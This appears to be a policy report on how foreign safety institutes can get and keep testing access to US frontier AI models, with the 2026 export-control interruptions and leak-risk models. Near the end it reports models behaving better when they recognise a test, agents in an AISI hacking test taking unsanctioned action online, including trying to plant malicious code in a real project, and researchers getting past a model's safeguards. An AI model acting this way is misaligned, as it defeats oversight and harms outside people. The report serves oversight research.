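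Members will also argue over who receives the raw findings. Scher and colleagues would send the United States and China everything the agency learns, unfiltered, to support their own checks. Other members would depend on what those two countries and the agency's head chose to share. A fairer rule would keep full transcripts with the agency and send all members the same report. Each member could also submit a few questions before the test and receive the answers. If the model found a flaw in software that runs Canadian power stations, Canada would receive the details at once, regardless of who else received them.

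In the same draft, only members of the ruling council pay for the agency, so two governments could deprive it of the money it needs. Contributions from all members, scaled to the size of their economies, would make it less dependent on the countries it inspects most.

The agency's staff could be fairly small. If five developers each released six models a year that needed testing, and ten testers spent 20 days on each model, the work would take about 27 full-time people. Doubling that to allow for building tests and writing reports gives about 54, roughly half the size of AISI's technical staff. The agency would face the same shortage of experts as rotating inspections, so it would probably have to borrow many of its staff from the national institutes.

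### Delay and weak terms

Treaties are slow, and models change quickly. In 2024 UN members agreed to hold a global dialogue on AI governance, but the first meeting took almost two years to arrange. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* reports that all 193 states met in Geneva in July 2026 and will meet again in May 2027. Belfield expects the full set of institutions to take years or even decades.

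A small group of governments could move faster, and fear can speed up cooperation. Baker and colleagues cite the Cuban Missile Crisis and the attacks of 11 September 2001 as shocks that led to quick and deep cooperation, even between rivals in the first case. A government that wants a treaty should have a short text ready before the next shock. But a treaty would come too late for the models due for release next spring, so its supporters need one of the other three designs in the meantime.

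Negotiators also tend to settle on what the least willing member will accept. The IAEA started modestly, with safeguards that covered only research reactors and small power reactors, but its later safeguards were far more intrusive. The greater danger with AI is that a weak minimum becomes the norm. A developer that now gives AISI a version of its model without safeguards might offer only the public version if the treaty required nothing more. The treaty should therefore state that its requirements are a minimum and that better bilateral terms remain in force.

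### Politics on the board

Board members may vote with their allies instead of following the evidence. In a two-member council where each side has a veto, a dispute about chip exports could stop unrelated inspections. Letting tests proceed without board approval would limit the damage, because a hostile board would have to act to stop them.

A treaty-based agency would not help governments agree on what to do about a bad result. In *Iran and the opportunities and limits of an "IAEA for AI"*, Brundage argues that such an agency would not be enough to prevent international crises over AI. The IAEA had inspected Iran for years before Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025. This is a strong reason not to expect inspections to keep the peace, but a weaker reason not to use them to obtain facts, which is most of what Canada wants from access.

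Penalties are also least effective against the strongest members. The United States has a veto in the Security Council, and few countries would impose sanctions on it over a delayed software test. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, assumes that great powers would comply with a treaty mainly to protect their reputations. A treaty makes a refusal illegal and embarrassing, which is more than the other designs can do, but a strong member could still refuse.

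### Rules that go out of date

A fixed cap on the number of operations used in training would soon allow more capable models, because developers keep finding ways to train with less computing. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that developers need about a third as much computing each year to reach the same level of ability. At that rate, a model trained at the cap after five years would match one that would have needed more than 200 times as much computing when the cap was set.

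Their draft lets the head of the agency change the limits immediately in an emergency, but the change lapses after 30 days unless the council approves it. Finke suggests a fixed period of restrictions, during which a new organisation works out when it would be safe to relax them. A testing treaty would go out of date more slowly, because it could cover "the most capable models at a given time" without setting a numerical threshold. The level of access would still need revising as models got better at recognising tests, so it belongs in a technical annex that the agency can update, while the right of access stays in the main text. The Chemical Weapons Convention similarly distinguishes technical changes from full amendments.

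### Too much knowledge in one place

An agency that tested every frontier model would know the weaknesses of all of them. Baker and colleagues warn that verification without enough restraint could expose secrets, hinder innovation and centralise power. They suggest, for example, that if a monitoring system can also enforce the rules, several parties should have to approve any enforcement action.

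As with pooled testing, everyone might also come to rely on a single test, and a national institute that had lent the agency its best people would struggle to notice a mistake in it. A testing treaty should therefore guarantee each member's own institute the right to repeat a test on the developer's servers, using its own questions. The agency would lose some efficiency and much of its authority, but members could check its results themselves.

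## What happens when the host state withdraws access

The US government interrupted foreign access to American frontier models twice between June and October 2026, first with a legal order and later with a request. The order was public within hours, but the request became known only because two people spoke to a reporter. It is still unclear exactly when the request started and ended.

| Date (2026) | What happened | Kind of act | Evidence |
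|---|---|---|---|
| 2 June | The US government sets up an early preview of new models | Executive order creating a voluntary scheme | Published text |
| 12 June | Foreign nationals lose access to Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Binding directive | Anthropic's statement and the letter itself |
| 26 June | Approved organisations get Mythos 5 back | Amended directive | Letter and Anthropic's statement |
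| 30 June | The Commerce Department lifts the controls | Withdrawn directive | Letter and Anthropic's statement |
| 17 July | US officials are said to approve the companies' lists of early users | Disputed | Two unnamed sources; the White House calls it voluntary |
| 1 September | Anthropic launches Mythos 5.1 without giving it to AISI | Unexplained | Press report; AISI's director acknowledged the lack of access |
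| 24 September (date of report) | The White House wants US tests before British ones | Request | Press report, which a British official confirmed |
| 11 October (date of report) | The White House drops the request | Withdrawn request | Press report without official comment |

### A preview, then a ban

Under the White House's executive order of 2 June, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), a developer can give federal agencies a model for up to 30 days before it goes to "other trusted partners". The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify, using a classified test of hacking ability. Participation is voluntary, and the order says it authorises no licensing requirement. It doesn't mention foreign governments. AISI might qualify as a trusted partner, but the developer and the US government would choose the partners together.

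Even a voluntary preview could leave foreign testers short of time. If the Californian developer with eight weeks before release gave the US government the full 30 days, everyone else would have 26 days left. That is about 19 working days, and Charnock and colleagues assume at least 20.

On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of the same model. It released Fable 5, which had heavy safeguards, to the public, and gave Mythos 5, which had fewer, to a small group of organisations that use it to defend computer networks through Project Glasswing. Three days later, at 5:21 on a Friday afternoon, the Commerce Department told Anthropic to suspend all access to both models by foreign nationals. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says this included the company's own foreign employees. *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), by the law firm Spencer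 Fane, says Anthropic had about 90 minutes to comply.

Anthropic switched both models off for everyone, including Americans, and they stayed off for 18 days. The directive had not ordered a worldwide shutdown, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality on the spot. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) notes that the ban covered cyber defenders in partner countries, who were among Mythos 5's intended users.

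Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick feared that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could deploy the models, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). The immediate cause was a report by Amazon researchers who had got past Fable 5's safeguards and used it to find software flaws. Anthropic says in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that several weaker models could find the same flaws. More than 80 cybersecurity executives signed an open letter calling the threat overstated.

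A person close to Anthropic also said the government had tested Fable 5 and approved its release, according to teiss' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*. If that is right, US government testing before release, which the White House later wanted, doesn't protect foreign users if the government changes its mind, as it did three days after launch.

### Whether using a model is an export

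The Commerce Department used an "is informed" letter, which privately tells one company that it now needs a licence for a particular export. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) gives the letter's two legal grounds. One is a power in a 2018 law to place interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a rule about military-intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia. Mayer Brown's lawyers know of no precedent for using these grounds to restrict every foreign person worldwide.

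They also doubt that using a hosted model is an export, because someone who uses a model through an API never receives the weights. In opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the department said that using cloud software remotely was not an export if no technology or source code changed hands. Congress has been considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests that the department doesn't already have it.

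The government's best reply is probably that access to a model's answers amounts to access to its technology, because someone could train a new model on a large number of those answers, a technique called distillation. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds this unconvincing, partly because under the department's own rules "theoretical or potential access" to a technology does not count as releasing it.

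The legal doubts are greatest for shallow access. According to the same essay, access to the weights probably does count as a release of technology. A tester who only asks the model questions therefore has a good argument that no licence is needed, but the argument is weaker for one who inspects its internals. Governments that negotiate for white-box access should expect the host to have a stronger legal basis for cutting it off.

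These doubts did little to help anyone in June. On 18 June, members of Congress asked the department to identify every legal authority it relied on (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026). An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June, but the department lifted the controls of its own accord a week later. Britain and the EU lobbied for exemptions, but *Anthropic’s Fable 5 Withdrawal Underscores Importance and Difficulty of ‘sovereign AI’ Strategies* (Chandler, 2026) cites reports that the administration would not heed the British requests.

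Access came back in stages. The second letter, of 26 June, lifted the licence requirement on Mythos 5 for named organisations and their foreign employees, and for Anthropic's own foreign employees. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that the requirement stayed in place for Fable 5. Anthropic described the approved organisations as American, so a French engineer at an approved power company could have regained access to Mythos 5 before the French government did.

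The department lifted all the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 was available worldwide the next day. Anthropic was still talking to the government about giving Mythos 5 to its international partners. AISI had the model by July, the month to which its account dates the Mythos 5 incident (AISI 2026). The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, began testing it only in September, after months of talks.

In its letter of 30 June, the department "reserves the right" to bring back the licence requirement if circumstances change or Anthropic breaks its commitments. As Spencer Fane points out, the letter sets no criteria for this and provides for no notice, hearing or appeal. Anthropic's published commitments include earlier access for American government testers, with company staff and computing power to help them, but nothing similar for foreign testers.

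### Requests, reports and a reversal

OpenAI had meanwhile accepted restrictions without an order. At the government's request, it initially released GPT-5.6 only to vetted partners (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). OpenAI said it had told the government who the partners were and called the arrangement a short-term step.

On 17 July CNBC reported, citing two people familiar with the matter, that the administration was now deciding which organisations got early access to new OpenAI and Anthropic models. The White House said participation was voluntary, according to *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026). Both accounts could be accurate, because a company that has just had two products offline for 18 days may well treat a voluntary process as compulsory.

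On 1 September Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 without giving it to AISI first. The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* cites the Financial Times' finding that this was the first time a developer had withheld a major model from the institute before launch. Anthropic didn't explain why, although it said it was working with the US government to widen access. AISI did test OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release at about the same time, so not all American developers had stopped cooperating.

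On 24 September, Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies to hold new models back from AISI until American agencies had tested them. Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026), a Reuters story, gives Politico's sources as a person familiar with the matter and a senior administration official. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day, according to Stan, who adds that the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director. The companies declined to comment. It seems likely that AISI didn't get Mythos 5.1 because of this request, but nobody has shown that.

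The senior official said the aim was to secure American systems before partners received the models, and that this had been the policy "with every new frontier model". If a new model can find flaws in software that US agencies use, they have good reason to see it first. But that justifies only a delay of a few weeks with a fixed end, and the published accounts of the request include no end date.

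On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had dropped the request. The Trump administration, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately respond when Reuters asked about it, according to The Straits Times. The two newspaper reports are 17 days apart, but the interruption may have been longer, since Mythos 5.1 had been out for 40 days by then. The British government evidently did not think the reversal had settled the matter, as it was reportedly preparing to call for international regulation (Butcher, 2026, *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*).

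The administration can use a more open procedure when it wants to. In November the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security restricted exports of advanced chips to overseas data centres that rent large amounts of computing power to companies from China and certain other countries. The bureau's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect on publication, but it sets out the conditions in full and gives the public 60 days to comment. Foreign testers have no comparable document on access to models.

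### What each design would have changed

A binding contract between Britain and Anthropic, instead of their memorandum, would have made little difference in June, because Anthropic could not have honoured it without breaking American law.

September was different because the White House made a request, which a company may decline. If a contract had promised AISI every new model 20 working days before launch, Anthropic could have answered that it had a legal duty to Britain. That would have helped, though perhaps only briefly. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* observes that a government can also command what companies offer voluntarily. Anthropic was also in a poor position to refuse, because the letter of 30 June let the department bring back the controls if the company broke its commitments. The full terms of those commitments are not public.

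In June, every member of a pool of safety institutes except CAISI would have lost access as quickly as AISI did. CAISI kept working throughout and tested both the old and the new safeguards on Fable 5. If the pool's rules had required CAISI to send its findings to the other members, they would have had some information about the models during the shutdown. But the Commerce Department, which runs CAISI, might not have allowed this while its own export ban was in force.

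A pool could have done more in September. The White House wanted American agencies to go first, and a pooled timetable could have put CAISI's tests in the first week. Identical terms for every developer would also have helped. RUSI argues that companies are more exposed to government pressure when they negotiate individually, and that a shared standard would give them more political weight to resist it.

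Rotating inspectors would have been the worst placed in June. The directive applied to foreign nationals inside the United States, so a Canadian inspector working in Anthropic's offices would have lost access that Friday evening with everyone else. The exemptions of 26 June might not have helped, because they covered employees of Anthropic and of approved organisations, and an inspector is neither. Inspectors licensed in advance might have kept access, but only if the directive had left existing licences in force.

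In September, inspectors already on site might have kept working if the request concerned only the transfer of models to AISI. They would also have known at once that something had changed, whereas the British public learned of it later from Politico.

A treaty would have made both withdrawals breaches if it had no exception that covered them. But treaties often let members set aside their obligations for national security, which was the justification in the June letter. A treaty with a broad national security exception would have made the June directive lawful.

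The most important detail would have been an export-licence exemption for the agency's testers. If Congress had included one in the law implementing the treaty, the Commerce Department could not have overridden it with a letter. Anthropic would still have switched the models off for the public, but it could have kept the agency connected without checking the nationality of millions of users. Congress could pass the same exemption for AISI without a treaty, which may be the easiest improvement to make to any of the four designs.

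To cover the September case, the treaty would have needed a rule on who gets access first. The United States would probably insist on seeing the model before other members, who could accept this if the treaty limited the preview to, say, ten working days and required the developer to finish the model that much earlier.

### A simple model of losing access

Two things can end a foreign government's access. The host can cut off every developer at once, or the developers can each decide to stop. Let *h* be the probability that the host cuts all channels in a given year, and *d* the probability that any one developer refuses on its own account. If a government has agreements with *k* developers, and they decide independently, the probability that it loses all access is

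*h* + (1 − *h*)*d*ᵏ

The first term covers the years when the host acts. In the remaining years, the government loses all access only if all *k* developers refuse, which has probability *d*<sup>*k*</sup>. The table uses *d* = 0.3 and two values of *h*. All the numbers are illustrative, and nobody has measured either probability.

| Number of developers | Loss if *h* = 0.2 | Loss if *h* = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
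| 1 | 0.44 | 0.37 |
| 2 | 0.27 | 0.18 |
| 3 | 0.22 | 0.12 |
| 5 | 0.20 | 0.10 |

If a government has one agreement, signing a second cuts its risk of losing access from 0.44 to 0.27, while halving *h*, the risk of a host cut-off, cuts it only to 0.37. If it has three, halving *h* helps more, cutting the risk from 0.22 to 0.12, while two more agreements cut it only to 0.20. The risk never falls below *h*, however many agreements the government signs.

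A treaty that legally bound every developer would bring *d* close to zero and leave a risk of about *h*. If *h* is 0.2, that is only slightly lower than the 0.22 risk a government could get with three ordinary agreements. On this measure, a treaty is worth years of negotiation only if it makes the host less likely to withdraw. The same goes for pooling and rotation.

The model leaves out several things, which don't all bias its results in the same direction. It assumes that developers decide independently, but they watch one another, and if they all always made the same choice, three agreements would be no safer than one. It also counts access as intact as long as one developer still cooperates, but OpenAI's cooperation would not help a government that needs to test Mythos 5.1 in particular.

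The host may instead target one company at a time. The June directive named only two models from one developer, so strictly it was not the event that *h* describes. Suppose the host also has a 0.2 chance of cutting off each developer separately. The risk then rises from 0.44 to 0.55 for a government with one agreement, but only from 0.22 to 0.27 for a government with three. Signing with several developers therefore protects against a host's dispute with one of them, such as the one between the US government and Anthropic.

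### Whether treaties hold the host

A treaty can slow withdrawal by requiring notice. A member of the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty may leave after giving the other members and the UN Security Council three months' notice and stating what extraordinary events have put its supreme interests at risk. Three months would cover all eight weeks in the Californian example. A foreign government that learned on 12 June that its access would end on 12 September could have finished testing Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and perhaps the versions that followed them on 1 September.

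North Korea's conduct under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty shows how a determined state deals with a notice period for withdrawal. It gave notice in March 1993 and suspended it in June, one day before the withdrawal would have taken effect. At the end of December 2002 it expelled the IAEA's inspectors. Ten days later it announced that it was leaving the treaty and said one more day's notice was enough because it had served the rest in 1993. The other members never agreed on whether this was valid, and North Korea tested a nuclear weapon in 2006.

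Iran withdrew access without leaving the NPT, so no notice period applied. After the Israeli and American bombing of June 2025, its parliament passed a law suspending cooperation with the IAEA. The law took effect on 2 July, and the agency's remaining inspectors left the country two days later. An agreement in September to resume inspections soon collapsed. By November 2025 inspectors had returned to some undamaged sites but not to the bombed enrichment plants, and the agency had been unable to verify Iran's stock of highly enriched uranium for five months.

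In November 1997 Iraq expelled the American members of a UN inspection team and said the others could stay. The chief inspector withdrew nearly all the others too, because a team whose membership the host controls isn't independent. After heavy diplomatic pressure on Iraq, the whole team, including the Americans, returned about a week later. International inspectors at an AI company would need to decide in advance whether the rest would withdraw if the US government barred inspectors of one nationality, such as the French.

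These three governments were hiding weapons programmes or stood accused of it, so the Open Skies Treaty is a closer comparison for the United States. The treaty lets members fly unarmed observation aircraft over one another's territory and requires six months' notice before a member leaves. The United States gave the required notice on 22 May 2020 and left on 22 November. But Congress had passed a law requiring 120 days' warning before any such notice. The administration didn't wait, arguing that Congress could not limit the president's power in this way.

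This case suggests that a treaty would give foreign testers some months of warning if the United States left openly, though one case can't support a general rule. The greater danger is a measure short of leaving, such as Iran's suspension or an export directive that an agency describes as temporary. A testing treaty should therefore keep members' duties in full force until the notice period ends and treat a suspension as a breach from the first day.

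A treaty might also make withdrawal more likely. AISI's arrangements with American companies attracted little political attention for almost three years, but a treaty would need a Senate vote or at least a public debate, and a later president could campaign against it. Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute, quoted in The Next Web, thinks Washington increasingly sees its lead in AI as a security asset. Someone with that view would have more reason to oppose a treaty agency than a memorandum with London. On balance, a treaty would probably lower *h*, mainly because formal exit is slow and public, but there is no good basis for estimating by how much.

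### What makes withdrawal costly

States have traditionally responded to lost access by withdrawing access in return. Russia left the Open Skies treaty in 2021, after the American exit had ended its flights over the United States. Foreign governments have almost no frontier models to withhold, but some have useful testers. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, says AISI has more overall capacity than CAISI. If so, the US government loses something when AISI stops testing American models, and it would lose more if AISI had routinely been sharing findings that CAISI couldn't produce itself. Britain could make this exchange explicit by offering findings in return for timely access.

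The effect on customers seems to matter more. The June directive cut off hundreds of millions of people, many of them American, from a product, and the government reversed it in 18 days. The September request cost no company a sale, and it might have lasted much longer if nobody had reported it. A foreign government could make such requests cost companies sales by barring a new model from its market until its own institute has tested it. The EU's legal right of access already rests on control of its market.

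Britain's threat not to buy a model works better against a company than against the host state. OpenAI wouldn't want to miss a British launch, but a US government that was willing to cut off every foreign user in June wouldn't care much if Britain refused to buy. Refusing would also leave British hospitals and banks without the model.

Publicity is easier to arrange. "Is informed" letters are confidential, but Anthropic announced the directive the same day and Bloomberg published the letter four days later. Questions from Congress and the lawsuit followed within another week. The September request caused no public argument until Politico reported it. Any of the four designs could require a developer to tell foreign testers within a day when a government has asked it to withhold a model, and to list at launch which institutes did and didn't test it. The US government could forbid such a notice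 by law, but it would then have to issue an order instead of relying on a quiet request.

A developer could also promise to challenge any order to withdraw access. Microsoft has told its European customers that it would go to court if any government ordered it to suspend its services there, according to RUSI. A similar promise to AISI wouldn't have kept Fable 5 online in June, since courts are slow. But the Commerce Department would at least have had to defend a weak legal position against a company that knew the technology, instead of against one of that company's customers.

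Woodward and Rogoyski describe access to frontier models as a privilege that the producing state can withdraw in days, without notice and regardless of alliances. It therefore makes sense for testers to run the most important tests first. The June shutdown covered 12 working days, so a 20-day test starting on the same day would have lost more than half its time.

The host can't take back tests that are already complete. AISI helped attack Fable 5's safeguards in the weeks before launch, and it kept what it had learned after the model went offline. But such knowledge goes out of date. Mythos 5.1 came out 12 weeks after Mythos 5, when ENISA was just starting on the older model. Results also remain available only if the tester holds them. A remote tester can store each day's scores in London, but the inspectors' notes in the earlier example stay in a safe in California, which they might not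 be able to reach after an order like the one in June. They could send home a cleared summary each week, but more sensitive material would then be held in more places.

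## How much each design adds to the risk of leaks

The harm from a leak depends on what gets out. Losing the weights would be worst, because a thief could run the model without its safeguards and nobody can recall a copy. Training secrets, meaning the methods and data behind the model, would help a rival build its own, though they lose value as methods change. News of an unreleased capability might move share prices or show a hostile government what is possible. Some findings are dangerous in themselves, such as an unpatched flaw in software that hospitals use or a working method for bypassing a model's safeguards.

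| Depth of access | Weights | Training secrets | Unreleased capabilities | Dangerous findings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black-box | No copy, but a large number of answers can help train an imitation | Very little | Yes | Yes, especially with safeguards off |
| Grey-box | No copy, but log-probabilities make imitation easier | Some, from documents about training | Yes, with better estimates | Yes |
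| White-box | A copy could get out if the set-up allows it | Most of them | Yes | Yes, including weaknesses visible only from inside |

Shallow access therefore protects the weights and training secrets fairly well but does little to protect other information that could leak. A tester who finds a software flaw by typing questions into the model knows as much about that flaw as one who has read the model's activations.

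Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026), in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, rate how much each kind of access would help an attacker. They consulted 39 experts for RUSI, with support from Google. They give the highest ratings overall to access that lets a tester change a model's internals, and the lowest to querying a model and reading its test results. But they still rate querying "high" for finding ways past safeguards and "medium" for theft, because an attacker could use the model's answers to imitate it. They rate test results "high" for accidental exposure.

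These ratings measure how useful the access is to an attacker, not how much damage would follow. Weaponising test results could be rated "low" and still cause serious damage if the results describe a flaw in a power station. The framework also covers private testing companies, not governments. Some of its protections are contract terms, such as a duty to destroy data, which a developer would find much harder to enforce against a foreign state than against a small company.

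### Leaks that happen anyway

Frontier AI companies already have leaks that don't involve foreign governments. Hurel and colleagues cite the case of a former Google engineer whom US prosecutors charged with stealing secrets about the hardware and software in the company's AI data centres. OpenAI has said that the Chinese company DeepSeek may have used large-scale automated queries to imitate OpenAI's models, which requires only a customer's access. A contractor working for Anthropic left a folder of fine-tuning guidance open to anyone with the link.

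The clearest example of a leak through outside access is Meta's LLaMA model. In February 2023, Meta sent the model, including its weights, to approved researchers, and all of it soon appeared on the file-sharing network BitTorrent. None of the four designs requires developers to share their weights.

### Counting the parties

Suppose that each party with access to a secret has a probability *p* of leaking it in a given year, and that the parties are independent. Each one keeps the secret with probability 1 − *p*, so all *n* of them keep it with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The chance of at least one leak is therefore

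1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

| Number of parties | *p* = 1% | *p* = 2% | *p* = 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 2% | 5% |
| 4 | 4% | 8% | 19% |
| 10 | 10% | 18% | 40% |
| 30 | 26% | 45% | 79% |

Nobody has measured *p*, so the table is useful only for comparisons. Cutting a group from ten careless institutes (5% each) to four lowers the risk from 40% to 19%. Keeping all ten and making them careful (1% each) lowers it to 10%. The members' security therefore matters at least as much as their number.

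The total risk also includes the developer's own chance of leaking the same secret. If that chance is 10%, four testers at 2% each raise the total from 10% to 17%. If the developer tightens its security until its own chance is 1%, the same four testers raise the total from 1% to nearly 9%. The testers add slightly more risk in the second case and account for most of the total. A developer with very strong security may therefore need more secure testers than a developer with ordinary security does.

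The formula is misleading when the parties' risks differ. If nine institutes each have a 1% chance of a leak and a tenth has a 10% chance, the chance of at least one leak is about 18%, almost the same as for ten institutes at 2% each. Removing the weak institute roughly halves that chance, while removing one of the others hardly changes it. Attackers increase the risk from the weak institute because they look for it.

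A single *p* also covers very different attackers. Tlaie and Farrell (2025), in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*, sort threats to remote testing by the attacker's resources and by how much intent each threat requires. The threats range from someone accidentally posting an access key online to a state's best hackers inferring a model's secrets from a chip's power use. An institute might be fairly safe from criminals but have little chance of stopping a state.

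The assumption of independence fails if institutes share software. If ten institutes all depend on one testing tool, a flaw in it could expose them all at once. In the extreme case, they all leak together or not at all, and the chance of any leak falls from 18% to 2%. This is an improvement if they all hold the same secret, because one leak is as bad as ten, but not if each holds different findings, because the average number of leaks stays the same.

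A shared facility replaces many small risks with one larger one. If it replaced ten institutes that each had a 2% chance of a leak, it would make a leak less likely as long as its own risk was below 18%. But it would hold findings about every developer's models and attract better attackers. If a leak there did three times as much damage, its risk would have to be below about 6% to reduce the expected damage.

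When inspectors work on the developer's premises, the formula needs a different *p* for each kind of secret. The inspectors never hold a copy of the weights, so the weights can't leak from their governments' computers, but the inspectors still take home whatever they remember.

### Remote queries, secure rooms and sealed chips

With remote queries, the weights stay on the developer's servers, and the developer can limit the number of queries, monitor them for suspicious patterns and cut off suspect accounts. The weak point is the login, which attackers could steal. In August 2025 attackers stole access tokens from the supplier of an AI chatbot and used them to take large volumes of data from its customers' Salesforce accounts. A safety institute's login could be more useful to attackers than a customer's, since it might give access to a version of the model without safeguards. Hurel and colleagues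 recommend physical security keys, logins that expire automatically, and access to only the functions a test needs.

Some of these protections interfere with testing. A developer that reviews every query to catch a thief also sees the test questions. The EU's draft rule on switching off logs would have kept the test questions private but made theft easier. As a compromise, a third party could keep the logs sealed and open them only after an alarm.

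Secure rooms keep the data in one building, on machines with no internet connection or a very slow one. A slow connection delays the theft of a large model. One with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte. A thief could send that in a little over two hours at one gigabit per second, but would need about three months at one megabit per second. A description of a training method is much harder to protect, because it fits on a few pages, which someone could send almost instantly over either line or memorize.

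In March 2025, Tlaie and Farrell preferred on-site testing but called it unfeasible, largely because governments would fear espionage. METR's work inside Anthropic shows that a developer will now accept an outside team from its own country, but it is weaker evidence that a developer would accept a team of foreign officials.

Confidential computing is meant to provide the security of a locked room without requiring anyone to travel. The test runs in a trusted execution environment, the sealed part of a chip, which first produces a signed record of the code it is running. Once the developer and the tester have both checked that record, the developer sends the encrypted weights and the tester sends encrypted questions. The chip decrypts both inside the sealed area and releases only the results they have agreed on, so neither sees what the other sent.

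Tlaie and Farrell thought this was the most promising way for testers and developers to keep their material private from each other, but they did not know whether it could handle models with billions of parameters. AISI has trialled privacy-protecting test infrastructure with OpenMined, a non-profit, as Beers and Toner describe in *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (2025). A trial can show that the steps work, but not that the chip would withstand a state with months to attack it. Both sides also have to trust the chip's maker, and a foreign government may hesitate if that maker is American. Homomorphic encryption, which performs calculations on data without decrypting it, would remove the need for that trust, but Tlaie and Farrell considered it far from ready for large language models.

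Governments rely on clearances and compartments to control what people do with a result after reading it, because none of this technology does. A clearance checks someone's past, which is only weak evidence of what they will do next year. Compartments limit each person to part of the secret. If five governments each receive a different fifth of a report, the chance that something leaks is the same as before, but a single leak exposes only a fifth. However, somebody has to read all five parts to see what they mean together.

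Compartments between countries can also exclude some partners altogether. In October 2026 the British government proposed limiting international information sharing under its cyber security bill to Switzerland, the European Economic Area and the Five Eyes alliance, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*. The bill doesn't govern AISI's test results, but a testing pool that used the same list would exclude Japan, Kenya, Singapore and South Korea.

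### Why testers want to see more

Developers would be safest from leaks if they limited every tester to black-box access. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026), written with the evaluation group AVERI, argues that this limit will soon make some tests nearly worthless, because models may behave better when they recognise a test.

In a joint project with OpenAI, Apollo Research edited the written-out reasoning of OpenAI's o3. When the researchers removed passages about whether the model was being tested, its rate of covert misbehaviour rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. When they inserted such passages, the rate fell from 24.5% to 18.6%. A tester can't make these edits through an ordinary black-box connection.

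Reading the chain of thought isn't enough either. When Anthropic tested Mythos Preview, it found signs of unspoken test awareness in 6.5% of cases, while the model mentioned that awareness in 0.8%. A tester who saw only the text would have missed most of the unspoken cases. Apollo Research therefore wants outside testers to have fine-tuning, models with reduced safeguards, raw chains of thought and activations. If a developer can reduce a model's awareness of tests, testers should be able to use an equivalent method.

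Much of this falls under the headings that Hurel and colleagues rate as riskiest. Fine-tuning changes the model's internals, and reading activations comes under the same heading as reading the weights. But the conflict is smaller than the ratings make it look. A tester can fine-tune a copy of the model on the developer's servers without changing the one customers use, and the developer can delete the copy afterwards. Someone who has a set of activations, unlike someone who has the weights, can't run the model.

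The volume of activations is a reason to keep them on the developer's servers. A model with 100 layers of 10,000 numbers each produces a million numbers for every fragment of text. At two bytes a number, that is two megabytes, compared with about four bytes for the text itself. Sending the activations to London would need a fast connection, which a developer guarding its weights wants to avoid. It makes more sense for testers to send their analysis software to the developer and take away a short table of results.

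Apollo Research is less convincing on security. It expects that isolated environments could make deeper access safe, but leaves the details for researchers to work out. It also has an interest in the outcome, because its business is testing models. Its experiments show that deeper access reveals more, which is a good reason to build the secure environment, but they don't show that anyone has built one that a foreign government could use.

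Deeper access can also produce more dangerous findings. A tester with white-box access can use the model's internals to search for a prompt that defeats its safeguards. If that prompt leaks, it may work for anyone with an ordinary account. Developers who allow AL3 will therefore probably need tighter control over both the results and the model.

### A containment failure at AISI

Problems can start on the tester's side, as they did in July 2026, but most agreements for remote testing treat the developer's servers as the place to guard. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes how AI agents in a hacking test took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations on the internet. In the most serious case, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real software project. A human maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

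AISI had been comparing two simulated networks by running seven models on them 122 times. It counted 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of those runs, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. It had given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against hacking to measure the most the models could do. Faulty instructions in some runs made the task look impossible by legitimate means, but unsanctioned actions also occurred in some correctly configured runs.

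The actions began on 25 July, and AISI's general security monitoring detected unusual traffic on 28 July. AISI stopped every run within an hour of the alert, but it had no system for monitoring the test in real time. AISI stresses that the agents did not break out of their test environment, because they already had permission to use the internet. That distinction matters for working out what went wrong, but it would probably do less to reassure a developer, because a model without its usual filters had still acted on the outside world from a foreign government's computers.

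The incident shows a gap in the protection that remote access offers, although it was not strictly a leak because no weights or training secrets got out. The model runs on the developer's servers, but the tools it uses as an agent may run on the tester's. If ten governments each build their own hacking range, each needs a team that can contain the agents.

Foreign governments aren't unusually bad at keeping models secure. Anthropic found four incidents at one private evaluation partner, which had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the open internet. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems in three of the incidents.

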